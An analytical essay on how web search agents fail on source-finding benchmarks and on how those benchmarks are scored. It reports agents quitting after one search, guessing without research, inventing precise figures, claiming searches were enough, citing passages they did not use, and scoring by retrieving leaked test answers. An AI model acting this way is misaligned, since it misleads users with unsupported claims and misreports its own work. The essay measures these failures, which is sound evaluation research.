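Every query in *Needle in the Web* comes from a real article, so an agent that reports no source exists is almost always wrong. Wang and colleagues score that report as incorrect, the same as a wrong page, so their accuracy figures don't measure how often agents gave up. Their traces show how two agents gave up on the mammography query.

### Two agents that gave up

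CognitiveKernel-Pro acts by writing short Python programs. Its instructions told it to be persistent, not to "give up easily", and to try another approach if one failed. For the mammography query, it planned a single step and wrote a program that worked like this:

1. Search the web for "CMMD dataset GPT-5 abnormality detection mammogram interpretation AI medical imaging".
2. Check whether the text of the results contains four exact phrases: "CMMD dataset", "GPT-5", "mammogram interpretation" and "AI for medical imaging".
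3. If it contains all four, answer with the first web address in the results. Otherwise, answer "No source found."
4. End the task.

At least one phrase was missing, so the program reported no source. The program didn't print the search results, so the model never saw them. The study may well have been among them, since DeepResearcher got it as the top result with a shorter query that used some of the same words. The phrase "AI for medical imaging" comes from the criterion, and a snippet about the right study could easily use different words.

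The agent's program had no branch for trying a second query, so the agent had in effect decided before searching to stop after one query. The program could also have returned a wrong page, because if the four phrases had appeared in four different results, it would have answered with whichever address came first.

Search-R1 searched for longer. After four searches, it had found a page for each criterion, according to its notes, and still needed one page that met all three. It couldn't open pages, but searching for the title of the Quantum Zeitgeist article with a few words about human experts might have brought up another passage from that article. Instead, it entered "No source found." as a search query. The results included unrelated pages, such as one about a Linux error message, and the trace ends there without an answer. The query was probably an abstention entered in the wrong place.

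The number of searches doesn't explain who succeeded, because DeepResearcher found a page with three queries and Search-R1 failed with five.

The wording of the task may have made it easier for agents to give up. Wang and colleagues told them to answer "No source found" if they were "unable to find the webpage", but didn't say how hard to look first. An agent that took this instruction literally could stop after one failed search.

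### Minimum effort

Bosse and colleagues found that agents tend to settle for an acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. The researchers kept their task prompts to a few sentences, partly because real users write short requests and partly to see how thorough agents are without being asked. The agents got some tips chosen from a list that included advice against giving up too quickly, but they still often decided at the first opportunity that they had finished. This was most noticeable in o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

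In the most extreme case, an o3 agent did no searches, declared that the data it needed was not available, and then returned a guess. The agent gave an answer, so this wasn't an abstention, but a user would have received two unsupported claims, one about what the web contains and one about the number.

Other agents did some research but stopped too soon. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had to find the best-performing example of a technology. It ran a few searches, found a leaderboard and reported the top entry, which was wrong. A GPT-4 Turbo agent had to add up numbers from several pages, but it found only one number and reported it as the total. When agents looked for datasets, they commonly turned the request into keywords and returned whatever was on the first few pages.

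Agents rarely reached the limit of 50 actions, so the limit wasn't why they stopped early. Runs generally took one to ten minutes, and longer runs didn't generally score higher. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were faster than average and near the top on most tasks. Stopping early could still be harmful, because a strong model may need fewer steps. A better test would make the same model search for longer on the same questions.

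The structure of a prompt can also affect how much research an agent does. Bosse and colleagues saw some commercial products invent an answer without doing any research when the prompt contained both the task and instructions for formatting the answer. They therefore asked for the research first and the formatting afterwards. The prompts in *Needle in the Web* combine the two, which may have encouraged some agents to stop early.

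On at least one task, Find Number, agents that fail seem much more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain. The task asks agents to find a reliable figure. A reader of FutureSearch's post about the benchmark argued that an agent that is right 70% of the time and otherwise gives no answer is fairly good, but that one that invents plausible numbers the other 30% of the time is "worse than useless". The post's author replied that about 70–80% of failures on this task seemed to be incorrect assertions. This was an informal estimate from looking over results and traces of 2025 models.

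### What a failed search proves

A failed search is evidence that no source exists, but usually weak evidence. Suppose a source exists with probability 0.9, and each search would find it with probability 0.3 if it does. The chance that n searches all miss an existing source is 0.7ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule:

P(source exists after n failures) = 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.1)

After one failure, this is 0.63 / 0.73, or about 0.86. The table also shows the results for two other starting probabilities.

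| Failed searches | Starting at 0.5 | Starting at 0.9 | Starting at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

If the starting probability that a source exists is 0.9, the agent needs seven failed searches before it is more likely than not that no source exists. In *Needle in the Web*, the starting probability is close to 1, so a source would still be more likely than not to exist even after ten failed searches. CognitiveKernel-Pro gave up after one search without reading the results.

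The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that when a source exists, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Real searches often aren't independent. If an agent rewords the same query ten times, all ten may fail for the same reason, such as a missing technical term. In the extreme case, ten near-copies of a query provide no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.86.

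There are also some sources that no search can find, for example because they are behind a paywall. Suppose this is true of a third of existing sources. After ten failures, the probability that a source exists is 0.76 instead of 0.20, but the probability that the agent could still find one is only about 0.04. The agent could reasonably stop and report "I found no source", but it would be wrong to report "no source exists".

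*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction in its instructions to language models. A model may treat a missing fact as a negative answer only if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question. If the evidence is partial, or complete only for another period or collection, the model should answer "unknown". Search results are nearly always partial, so under this rule a search agent can hardly ever conclude that a claim has no source anywhere.

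Absence is easier to prove in a closed collection. *GroundEval* (2026), a test of agents that work with company records, includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident. When the correct answer is "no", an agent that gives it scores well only if it also looked in the places where the review should be, which the test lists. Nobody has such a list for the whole web, but a tester could write a partial one for many claims. For the Ostmere ferry, it might include the company's website, the local newspapers and the official transport statistics. An agent that reported that no source exists without checking any of them would have stopped early, even if it was right.

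### When guessing pays

Whether an agent should abstain depends on how the test treats wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. An agent that is right with probability p can expect to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

by answering. This is more than 0 only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% confident, and if it costs 9 points, when it is more than 90% confident. If it costs nothing, any chance of being right makes it worth guessing.

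Neither *Needle in the Web* nor Find Original Source, the task of tracing a claim, penalizes wrong answers. An agent would therefore get the highest possible score by never abstaining, and training a model on these scores would teach it to guess. CognitiveKernel-Pro and Search-R1 sometimes abstained anyway, although returning a random search result would not have lowered their scores.

The right penalty depends on what a real user does with the answer. If a right page saves 20 minutes of searching and a wrong one takes a minute to check, c is about 0.05, and a page is worth suggesting if the agent is more than 5% confident in it. If an editor prints the statement without opening the link, a wrong page could do far more harm than a right page does good. Ideally, the agent would return a page it is unsure about and say so, but a test that accepts only an address or "No source found" gives no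 credit for stating that uncertainty.

Replies are harder to grade when agents can hedge. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a model judge counts a response as an abstention if it says "I don't know", otherwise expresses high uncertainty or points out a problem with the question. An answer without sufficient caveats doesn't count. o3's guess about the unavailable data might well have counted as an abstention by this standard, although Bosse and colleagues would score only the number.

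A test can also make abstention worthwhile without penalising wrong answers, by including claims that have no source and giving a point for abstaining on them. The agent should then compare the chance that its best page is right with the chance that no source exists. In the example with a starting probability of 0.9, the chance that no source exists is 14% after one failed search, so the agent should submit a page that has a 20% chance of being right. After ten failed searches, the chance that no source exists is 80%, so the agent should abstain.

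### News questions with false premises

Some questions in Find Number test this, because the agent has to report that no reliable source gives the number. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on a larger scale in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. They wrote multiple-choice questions from BBC News articles in February 2026 and gave them to chatbots with web search, usually within a day of each article's publication. The best chatbots got about 95% right.

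They then altered some of the questions to include a false premise and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". For example, one article reported the Center for Progressive Reform's estimate that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative policy plan. The altered question asked for the Heritage Foundation's estimate, and 53% was among the options.

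Four chatbots each answered 100 of these questions. Suzgun and colleagues recorded how often each chatbot flagged or corrected the question's false premise in its reasoning, and how often its final answer was correct.

| Model | Flagged the false premise (%) | Correct final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

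On the unaltered questions, all four models scored between 88% and 96%. GPT-5's 19% is barely above the 17% expected from random guessing. With 100 questions per model, the standard error is about five points, so the order of Gemini and Claude is uncertain, but the difference between Grok and GPT-5 is not due to chance.

Noticing a problem and abstaining because of it are separate skills. Claude flagged the false premise in 78 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so in at least 32 cases it noticed the problem and still chose a wrong option. At least 11 times, Grok answered correctly without flagging anything. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to its searches, which often brought up the correct facts.

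The scores may be a little harsh. In a free conversation, the best reply to the Project 2025 question would be that the figure is 53% but comes from a different organisation. A chatbot that knew this had to choose between "53%", which is wrong for the Heritage Foundation, and "Insufficient information", which oddly describes what it had found. Suzgun and colleagues also caution that the questions cover only four days of English-language news and are better suited to probing the chatbots' limits than to measuring everyday use.

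The test also doesn't measure how often these chatbots abstain when they shouldn't. The ordinary questions had no option for abstaining, and Suzgun and colleagues treat the score on the altered questions as the abstention rate. A program that always chose "Insufficient information" would therefore have had the highest score on the altered questions.

Other tests avoid this by mixing in questions that do have an answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses AbstentionBench, in which 44.7% of 8,220 prompts are unanswerable, so a model that always abstains fails on the other 55.3%. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One version includes the right answer and the other replaces it with another wrong one, so a model should abstain only on the second. Because nothing else changes, a difference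 in a model's behaviour must come from the missing answer or from chance. Each model answers each version three times to reduce the role of chance.

The same design would work for testing source-finding on a frozen web. A tester could give an agent each claim twice, once with the supporting page in the collection and once with that page and all its copies removed. The first run would show how often the agent wrongly reports that no source exists, and the second would show how often it returns a wrong page when the collection contains no source.

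### Business figures that nobody publishes

*DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention as part of longer research tasks. In each of 100 tasks, an agent fills in a table by answering eight questions about each of eight companies or similar entities. An answer can be a precise value, a range or "not available". When the correct answer is "not available", the agent earns 1 point for giving that answer with a justification, 0.5 for a wide range with an explanation of the method, and 0 for any precise value. The benchmark caps the number of these cells in each task, so an agent can't do well by abstaining everywhere.

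One cell required the gross margin on Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, a chip for running AI models, in the 2024 financial year. Qualcomm doesn't publish this figure, and no authoritative research firm has estimated it. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 52.3% and cited a blog post, DeepSeek V4 Flash returned a range of 40% to 55%, and Claude Opus 4.7 returned "not available". The logs show that all three ran comparable searches and found comparable sources, so their answers differed because they drew different conclusions from the lack of a reliable source.

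Two annotators classified 500 wrong or incomplete cells. The model had given a precise value when the right answer was a range or "not available" in 22% of those from the four best models and 38% of those from the other five, even though the prompt told models not to "fabricate precision" and to say so if they couldn't verify a number. Failure to find an available source caused 14% of the errors in the first group and 12% in the second. False abstentions presumably fall into this category, which would make them rarer than invented precision.

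*DEEPWEB-BENCH*, a test of business analysis, requires agents to fill in 64 cells at a time, which may encourage them to put something in every cell. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem in an agent called Step Deep Research, which tended to make up data when it lacked evidence for a required part of its report.

The agents in Xie and colleagues' test also left most of their 200 tool calls per task unused, averaging between 25 (Opus 4.7) and 42 (GPT-5.5), less than one call per cell. One company report can fill several cells, but 25 calls were probably still too few to check everything, because the reference answers for a task cite about 22 different pages and an agent would have to search for most of these before opening them. A 30-minute limit may have cut some runs short. Agents that made more calls didn't reliably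 score higher. Opus 4.7 made the fewest and had the second-highest score, while MiniMax M2.7 made almost as many as GPT-5.5 and came second to last.

### When agents stop

Other studies from 2026 found that some agents stop too early and others search for too long. *HALT* (2026) uses a small language model to check, after each round of searching, whether the evidence covers every part of the question. An agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model stopped before its evidence was complete on 51%, 64% and 79% of the questions in three test sets. A smaller agent, with 3 billion parameters, often kept searching after it had all the evidence it needed.

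*CAVEAT* (2026) found early stopping in a much stronger model. In its tests, agents shop on a website that can influence which products they see first. In all 50 of its failures on the hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked at only the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one. Agents often said they had searched enough, whether they failed or succeeded, so such a statement is weak evidence of a thorough search. An agent tracing a claim faces a similar risk, because pages that repeat the claim may rank above the original source.

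*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* found that on BrowseComp-Plus, the amount of searching was only weakly related to answer quality. The best agents sent far fewer redundant queries than the others. The paper concludes that an agent should stop when it has enough evidence, rather than after a certain number of steps.

### Does longer searching help?

More steps help if the agent uses them to try something new. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on the open model of that name, describes a method that discards everything the agent has read once that text reaches 72,000 tokens, then makes the agent start again. With up to 1,000 steps, the model scored 66.0% on BrowseComp. The report describes a direct trade-off between the number of steps and accuracy. *W&D* (2026) varied how many tool calls an agent makes at once. More calls per turn always helped when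 the limit was 10 turns, but a moderate number worked best when the limit was 100.

Starting again may work well on BrowseComp because separate attempts explore different directions. *Explore Before Committing* attributes about 78% of failed runs on this benchmark to the stage before the agent had found a reliable direction. It also measured how similar the queries were across five runs on the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1. On BrowseComp, the similarity fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third, so a new attempt's searches were fairly independent of the old ones. On two other benchmarks, it stayed above 0.54, so new attempts there would be more likely to repeat old failures.

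BrowseComp may also exaggerate the benefits of persistence, because all its questions have an answer. If a claim has no source, each extra search is another chance to find a page that looks like a source but isn't. If this chance is 5% per search, again assuming independence, the agent has about a 40% chance of finding at least one such page in ten searches.

Telling an agent to persist seems to be less effective than checking its work from outside. CognitiveKernel-Pro had such an instruction and stopped after one search. However, Bosse and colleagues speculate that a system prompt made ChatGPT more thorough than their own agent, which used the same model, o3. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches for agents that look for better solutions to a research problem, rather than for web pages. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that asked the agent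 to borrow ideas from other fields changed where it started, but it still stopped after one shallow pass. A separate program that kept the agent from finishing too soon made it search further. In one run the agent still ended up with the solution it had started from, so the extra work didn't force it to invent an improvement.

Such a program needs a rule for when to let the agent stop. *Don't Stop Early* (2026) has the system write down what would count as sufficient evidence before each research step begins. For a source-finding agent, sufficient evidence could be a page that meets all three criteria, with the passage that shows it meets each one. But this kind of rule can't end a search when no source exists.

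*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) uses a controller that tracks whether searches still find new documents and whether the queries are becoming repetitive. If the agent is stuck, the controller first prompts it to change direction and gives it several rounds to recover. It stops the search only after many rounds with almost no new documents and several failed interventions. If part of the question is still unanswered, it favors another intervention over stopping. On the mammography query, this controller would have made CognitiveKernel-Pro search again, and would probably have prompted Search-R1 to stop copying the criteria word for word.

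## Telling search apart from memory

A model can score well on a search test by finding information it didn't have, or by remembering the answer and using the web, at most, to confirm it.

On the BrowseComp question about the short-lived television series of the 1990s, a model trained on old cast lists may immediately guess the series from memory, then search for its title and find a page where the cast fits. The search only confirms the guess, even though the trace looks like research.

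Suppose someone wants a page reporting that the Ostmere ferry changed its winter timetable last Tuesday. The page didn't exist when the developer trained the model, so the model can't have memorized it. The model could guess that the ferry company's news page has the announcement, but it would have to open that page to check. Memory is more useful for older documents, such as the papers in CiteME, many of which o1-preview could name without any tools.

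### BrowseComp scores since 2025

BrowseComp, released in April 2025, requires a short answer but not a page that supports it. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a list of scores from November 2025, lists OpenAI's Deep Research at 51.5%, GPT-5 at 54.9% and ChatGPT agent at 68.9%. Developers have reported much higher scores in 2026.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | Date |
|---|---|---|
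| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | February 2026, corrected in March |
| Claude Mythos 5, one agent | 88.0 | June 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5, several agents | 93.3 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5 | September 2026 |

The first score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. The two Mythos 5 scores come from R&D World (2026), which took them from Anthropic's system card for that model. The last three come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model. Those three are too close to rank, because the standard error at this level is about 0.8 percentage points with 1,266 questions.

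The software around a model also affects its score. According to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, Google reported 85.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models in the same agent program and measured 67.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike many commercial agents, their program didn't summarise earlier steps to save space.

Scores are much lower on tests that require the agent to return the page or document itself. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 9% on AutoResearchBench, and the best published score on *Needle in the Web* is about a third.

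This gap doesn't show that BrowseComp scores come mostly from memory, because the tests also differ in their clues, search tools and the age of the models tested. To measure how much memory contributes, researchers have to give a model the same questions with and without search.

### Answering without tools

Bosse and colleagues tested models without tools on all 89 tasks in the original Deep Research Bench. They gave each model the task in one prompt, then used a second prompt to format the answer. On Validate Claim, where the model estimates the probability that a claim is true, the average score was 0.61 without tools and 0.62 for agents that searched the live web. Memory helped less on the other tasks, and on Derive Number and Gather Evidence the models could hardly produce a correct answer without searching.

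The result for Validate Claim seems to suggest that the models already knew the answers, but the scoring rule makes this doubtful. If the agent gives probability a and the human analysts gave h, then:

score = 1 − |a − h| / max(h, 1 − h)

An agent that always answers 50% scores at least 0.5 under this rule. If the analysts put a claim at 20% or 80%, the agent scores 1 − 0.3/0.8 = 0.625, slightly above both averages, 0.61 and 0.62. So the averages may be close only because searching added little to a cautious guess.

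Bosse and colleagues also aren't sure whether the models remembered the topics or were just good at judging what is plausible. A model that knows Tesla makes battery cars can doubt the story about a hydrogen-powered "Model H" without remembering anything about it. The models with the most recent training data didn't do clearly better without tools, which is some evidence that the models were using judgement rather than memory. Either way, a model that judges the claim correctly without searching has no page to show the user.

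Models can answer a larger share of BrowseComp questions from memory. Fan and colleagues gave six models four attempts at each question without tools, and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp this way, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 20.4%. With tools, they scored 73.0% and 69.8%. The scores with tools alone don't show that search contributed far more to DeepSeek's result.

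Allowing four attempts makes memory look stronger than it would in ordinary use. If MiniMax got each of its solved questions right only once in four tries, its average for a single attempt would be 11%. The 44.5% therefore shouldn't be subtracted from an ordinary BrowseComp score.

### Searching when the evidence is missing

Fan and colleagues then took the fixed document collection in BrowseComp-Plus and removed every document that supported an answer. The agents could still search, but found only irrelevant or misleading documents. On average, six models solved 26.1% of the questions without tools and only 6.2% when searching the reduced collection. MiniMax's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

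Fan and colleagues argue that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when the search finds no support for it. That makes sense if the user wants an answer, but if the user wants a source, the agent should drop an answer it can't support and say that it found nothing. The scores don't separate agents that did this from agents that switched to a wrong answer, though only switching to a wrong answer is a mistake when the task is to find a source.

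The traces give clearer evidence that agents rely on their own reasoning. Fan and colleagues checked where the key information in each query first appeared. In more than half of the queries, it first appeared in the model's reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share passed 60% later in the runs. When a search returned supporting evidence, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

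### Questions about recent events

To reduce the role of memory, Fan and colleagues built LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions written by people. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the set. The facts come from regularly updated records of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Fan and colleagues left out famous events, which a developer might add to a model soon after they happen, and questions whose answers were likely to change.

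Reviewers then looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence and rejected the question if they found enough. They also rejected any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table shows some of the scores with tools, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Difference (points) |
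|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | −28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | −27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | −34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | −23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | −32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | −13.8 |

People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that the new questions are no harder to answer by searching, and that the models scored lower on them because they could no longer rely on memory.

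Memory probably explains much of the drop, but I doubt that it explains all of it.

If memory alone explained the drop in scores, the models that knew the most answers should have fallen the furthest. Without tools, GLM 5.1 solved about half as many questions as MiniMax (23.3% against 44.5%), yet its score fell slightly further. Another possible cause is that many of the new facts are in specialised databases, and SGR-BENCH found that agents often use the search forms and filters of such sites wrongly.

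The ranking changed less than the scores. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from last of the 11 models to sixth, but the same three models led both tests. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74, where 1 means an identical order, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. BrowseComp is therefore still a rough guide to which models search well, but it is poor at predicting how often they will succeed on obscure recent facts.

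*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) used better-known events. A program collected news articles about major events, and GPT-5.1 wrote questions that required facts from several articles about the same event. The main test has 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Agents could make up to five searches and open up to five pages.

| Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
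|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 84.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 60.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 14.0 | 48.0 |

GPT-5.2 reached 90% with OpenAI's own search tool. These agents were clearly finding information they didn't already have, so agents can search without help from memory, despite their low scores on LiveBrowseComp. They do much better when many news outlets have covered the event.

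A model can score low with search because of formatting errors rather than poor searching. Kimi K2 Thinking failed to write its search or browsing commands in the right format on 44% of the questions.

Models can also guess the answers to some recent questions. One question was about which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, and several models correctly inferred without searching that it was the CIA, because of the agency's history of covert operations. A test that also required a supporting page would give no credit for this guess alone.

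### Background knowledge as part of searching

Some reliance on memory is reasonable, because people who search well also use what they know. A librarian tracing the Ostmere passenger figure knows that ferry companies publish annual reports, and searches for one before reading travel websites. That query would count as the searcher's own reasoning under Fan and colleagues' measure, but it is better than most queries that copy words from the previous page of results. Bosse and colleagues likewise expect agents to apply their prior beliefs when judging a claim.

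Guessing a source from memory and then checking it is also a sound method, if the agent actually checks the page. If the page supports the claim, the user has no reason to mind that the agent thought of it before searching.

Success from memory may not carry over to other claims. An agent that does well on claims about 1990s television series may have little relevant background knowledge when a claim comes from last week's local newspaper. An agent that starts with a firm guess may also accept a page that only seems to confirm it. A test can allow background knowledge and still avoid misleading results if it requires a supporting page and includes enough claims that the model is unlikely to have memorized.

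### Leaked answers

An agent with web search may also find the test's answers online, because researchers often publish their test questions and answers for others to use. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for this in three of Perplexity's search agents. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from a popular dataset-sharing site for about 3% of the questions.

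When Han and colleagues blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by roughly 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak added only about half a point to the overall score. But copies also exist on other sites, so blocking one site doesn't remove the whole effect.

Leaks can be much more common in older tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied medical exam questions, which many study websites reprint. For 60 of 100 sampled questions from one such test, Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and its answer. Across six tests, they estimate that leaks raised the agents' scores by up to 4%. That estimate compares questions with and without leaks, which may differ in difficulty, so Han and colleagues' blocking experiment is stronger evidence that leaks raise scores.

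BrowseComp has leaked too, though the known effect on recent scores is small. In March 2026, Anthropic ran a better check on Claude Opus 4.6's results and found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Marking them wrong lowered its score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents, the check flagged 11 questions. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right.

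If a query from *Needle in the Web* leaks onto a web page, that page contains all three of the query's criteria, so a careless judge might accept it as the answer.

### The cost of each remedy

Using fresh questions is the most direct way to keep agents from answering from memory, and it also gives leaks less time to spread. Zhang and colleagues produced more than 1,100 questions for only about $700, and plan a new release every quarter. Automatic checks miss some bad questions, though, and the person who reviewed the main test rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed them.

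Questions written by people take far more work to write. If each of the three testers spent the full 30 minutes on every question that LiveBrowseComp kept, their attempts alone took about 500 hours. Fresh questions also become outdated as developers train new models on later data. Replacing them solves this but makes it hard to compare a model's score on the new set with an older model's score on the old one.

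*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes a fully automatic system for replacing questions that have been public for too long. On the system's first 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, the tested models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

A frozen web, where agents search stored pages, keeps out answers posted after the pages were saved. But newer models still learn about later events in training, so Bosse and colleagues expect to need to collect new pages and rerun the whole benchmark periodically. They also warn that a better agent might search in a way nobody foresaw and need pages that weren't saved.

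Keeping the tasks unpublished makes leaks less likely. Bosse and colleagues published one example of each of their eight kinds of task and kept the rest private. As a result, outsiders can't check the other questions or the lists of accepted answers, which matters in a task with only 11 claims. A model can also still answer a private question from memory if the fact is well known.

About a quarter of Bosse and colleagues' tasks have answers in research that is already online, so they block those pages during the test. They couldn't block pages in commercial products such as ChatGPT, so they had to leave these tasks out when testing those products.

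## From test scores to the reliability of AI research assistants

The best systems in *Needle in the Web* found the right page for about a third of the queries in 2025. To conclude from this that a research assistant built on such a model will often mislead its users, we have to assume that the test resembles what assistants do, that failures like those in the test would lead to unsupported statements in real use, and that users wouldn't notice them.

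### From a low score to an unreliable assistant

The main objection to the first premise is that users usually supply the names and dates that the test removes, and assistants search with them. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Most of the words in the assistants' first queries came from the conversation. Later queries became more specific, with exact dates, places and names.

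Users also ask questions that no single page answers. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,077 information-seeking queries from real chatbot conversations of 2023 to 2025, then trained classifiers to sort more than 1.8 million prompts. About 60% of the information-seeking queries were analytical, meaning they called for comparison, judgement or advice. One user asked whether a "tough on crime" approach works better than harm reduction. A good answer has to combine several pages, which Wang and colleagues deliberately rule out. The other 40% are closer to the test, such as whether someone allergic to azithromycin can take amoxicillin, which a single good page could answer.

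Find Original Source keeps the names and numbers, so it resembles real use more closely, but its 11 claims are too few to judge any assistant.

An assistant usually finds pages before it writes a sentence, but the second premise assumes that it has the sentence first and then needs a page to support it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines reports from a system in which one agent makes a plan, others write one-page research notes, and a final agent writes the report from the plan, the notes and a numbered list of verified addresses. If the research agents never find the ferry's annual report, the final text may leave out passenger numbers. That omission can be a serious fault, but it doesn't give the user an unsupported statement.

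However, models choose some citations after writing the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a small open model and three search agents trained from it, including Search-R1. Each model answered questions from five fixed passages and gave one citation per sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words from a sentence into a passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again.

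In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still available. It cited the summary because the summary now ended with four words from the model's sentence.

The original model's citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The three search agents had similar rates, so training them to answer correctly hadn't made them cite more carefully. In an earlier test, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) inserted a statement from Command R+'s answer into random documents, and the model cited these documents in 12% of cases.

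Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, meaning that the model didn't use the passage it cites. That conclusion seems too strong. The experiment shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but the citation it gave before the change may have been good, as it was in the Heath Ledger example.

Even an assistant that adds citations after writing its answer typically chooses among pages it already has. That is far easier than finding one page on the whole web, so a low score in *Needle in the Web* doesn't imply that the assistant will choose badly. An assistant can also make unsupported statements by finding a good page and misreporting it, and a source-finding score doesn't count these errors.

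An objection to the third premise is that a user can open the link and see whether the page supports the sentence. But the objection depends on how often users do this, and an assistant whose links nearly always supported its sentences would need little checking.

### Do the linked pages support the report?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested finished reports directly. They gave 14 models research questions from BrowseComp and *DeepResearch Bench* (not Bosse and colleagues' benchmark, despite the name). Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. A program then split the report into sentences and paired each one with its link. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the uncited sentences before it.

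Each pair of sentence and link went through three checks:

- *Link works:* a program tries to open the page. Missing pages, blocked pages and timeouts fail.
- *Relevant:* a model judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- *Supports:* a model judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The pair fails if the page contradicts them or doesn't contain them, or if the judge is uncertain.

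Onweller and colleagues call the third check "Fact Check" and its result factual accuracy. The check measures something close to support, because a false sentence passes if the page makes the same mistake. The table shows the percentage of pairs that passed each check for nine of the models.

| Model | Link works | Relevant | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
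| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2 | 89.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.4's links almost always worked and led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of those pages supported the sentence that cited them. The three open models in the study produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

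The support figures are probably somewhat too low. A link at the end of a paragraph may be meant to support only the last sentence, but the program treats it as a citation for the earlier ones too. The relevance judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, and if the support judge had the same limit, it would have missed a statistic deep in a long report. Model judges also make mistakes. I would trust the differences between the three columns more than the exact figures in any of them.

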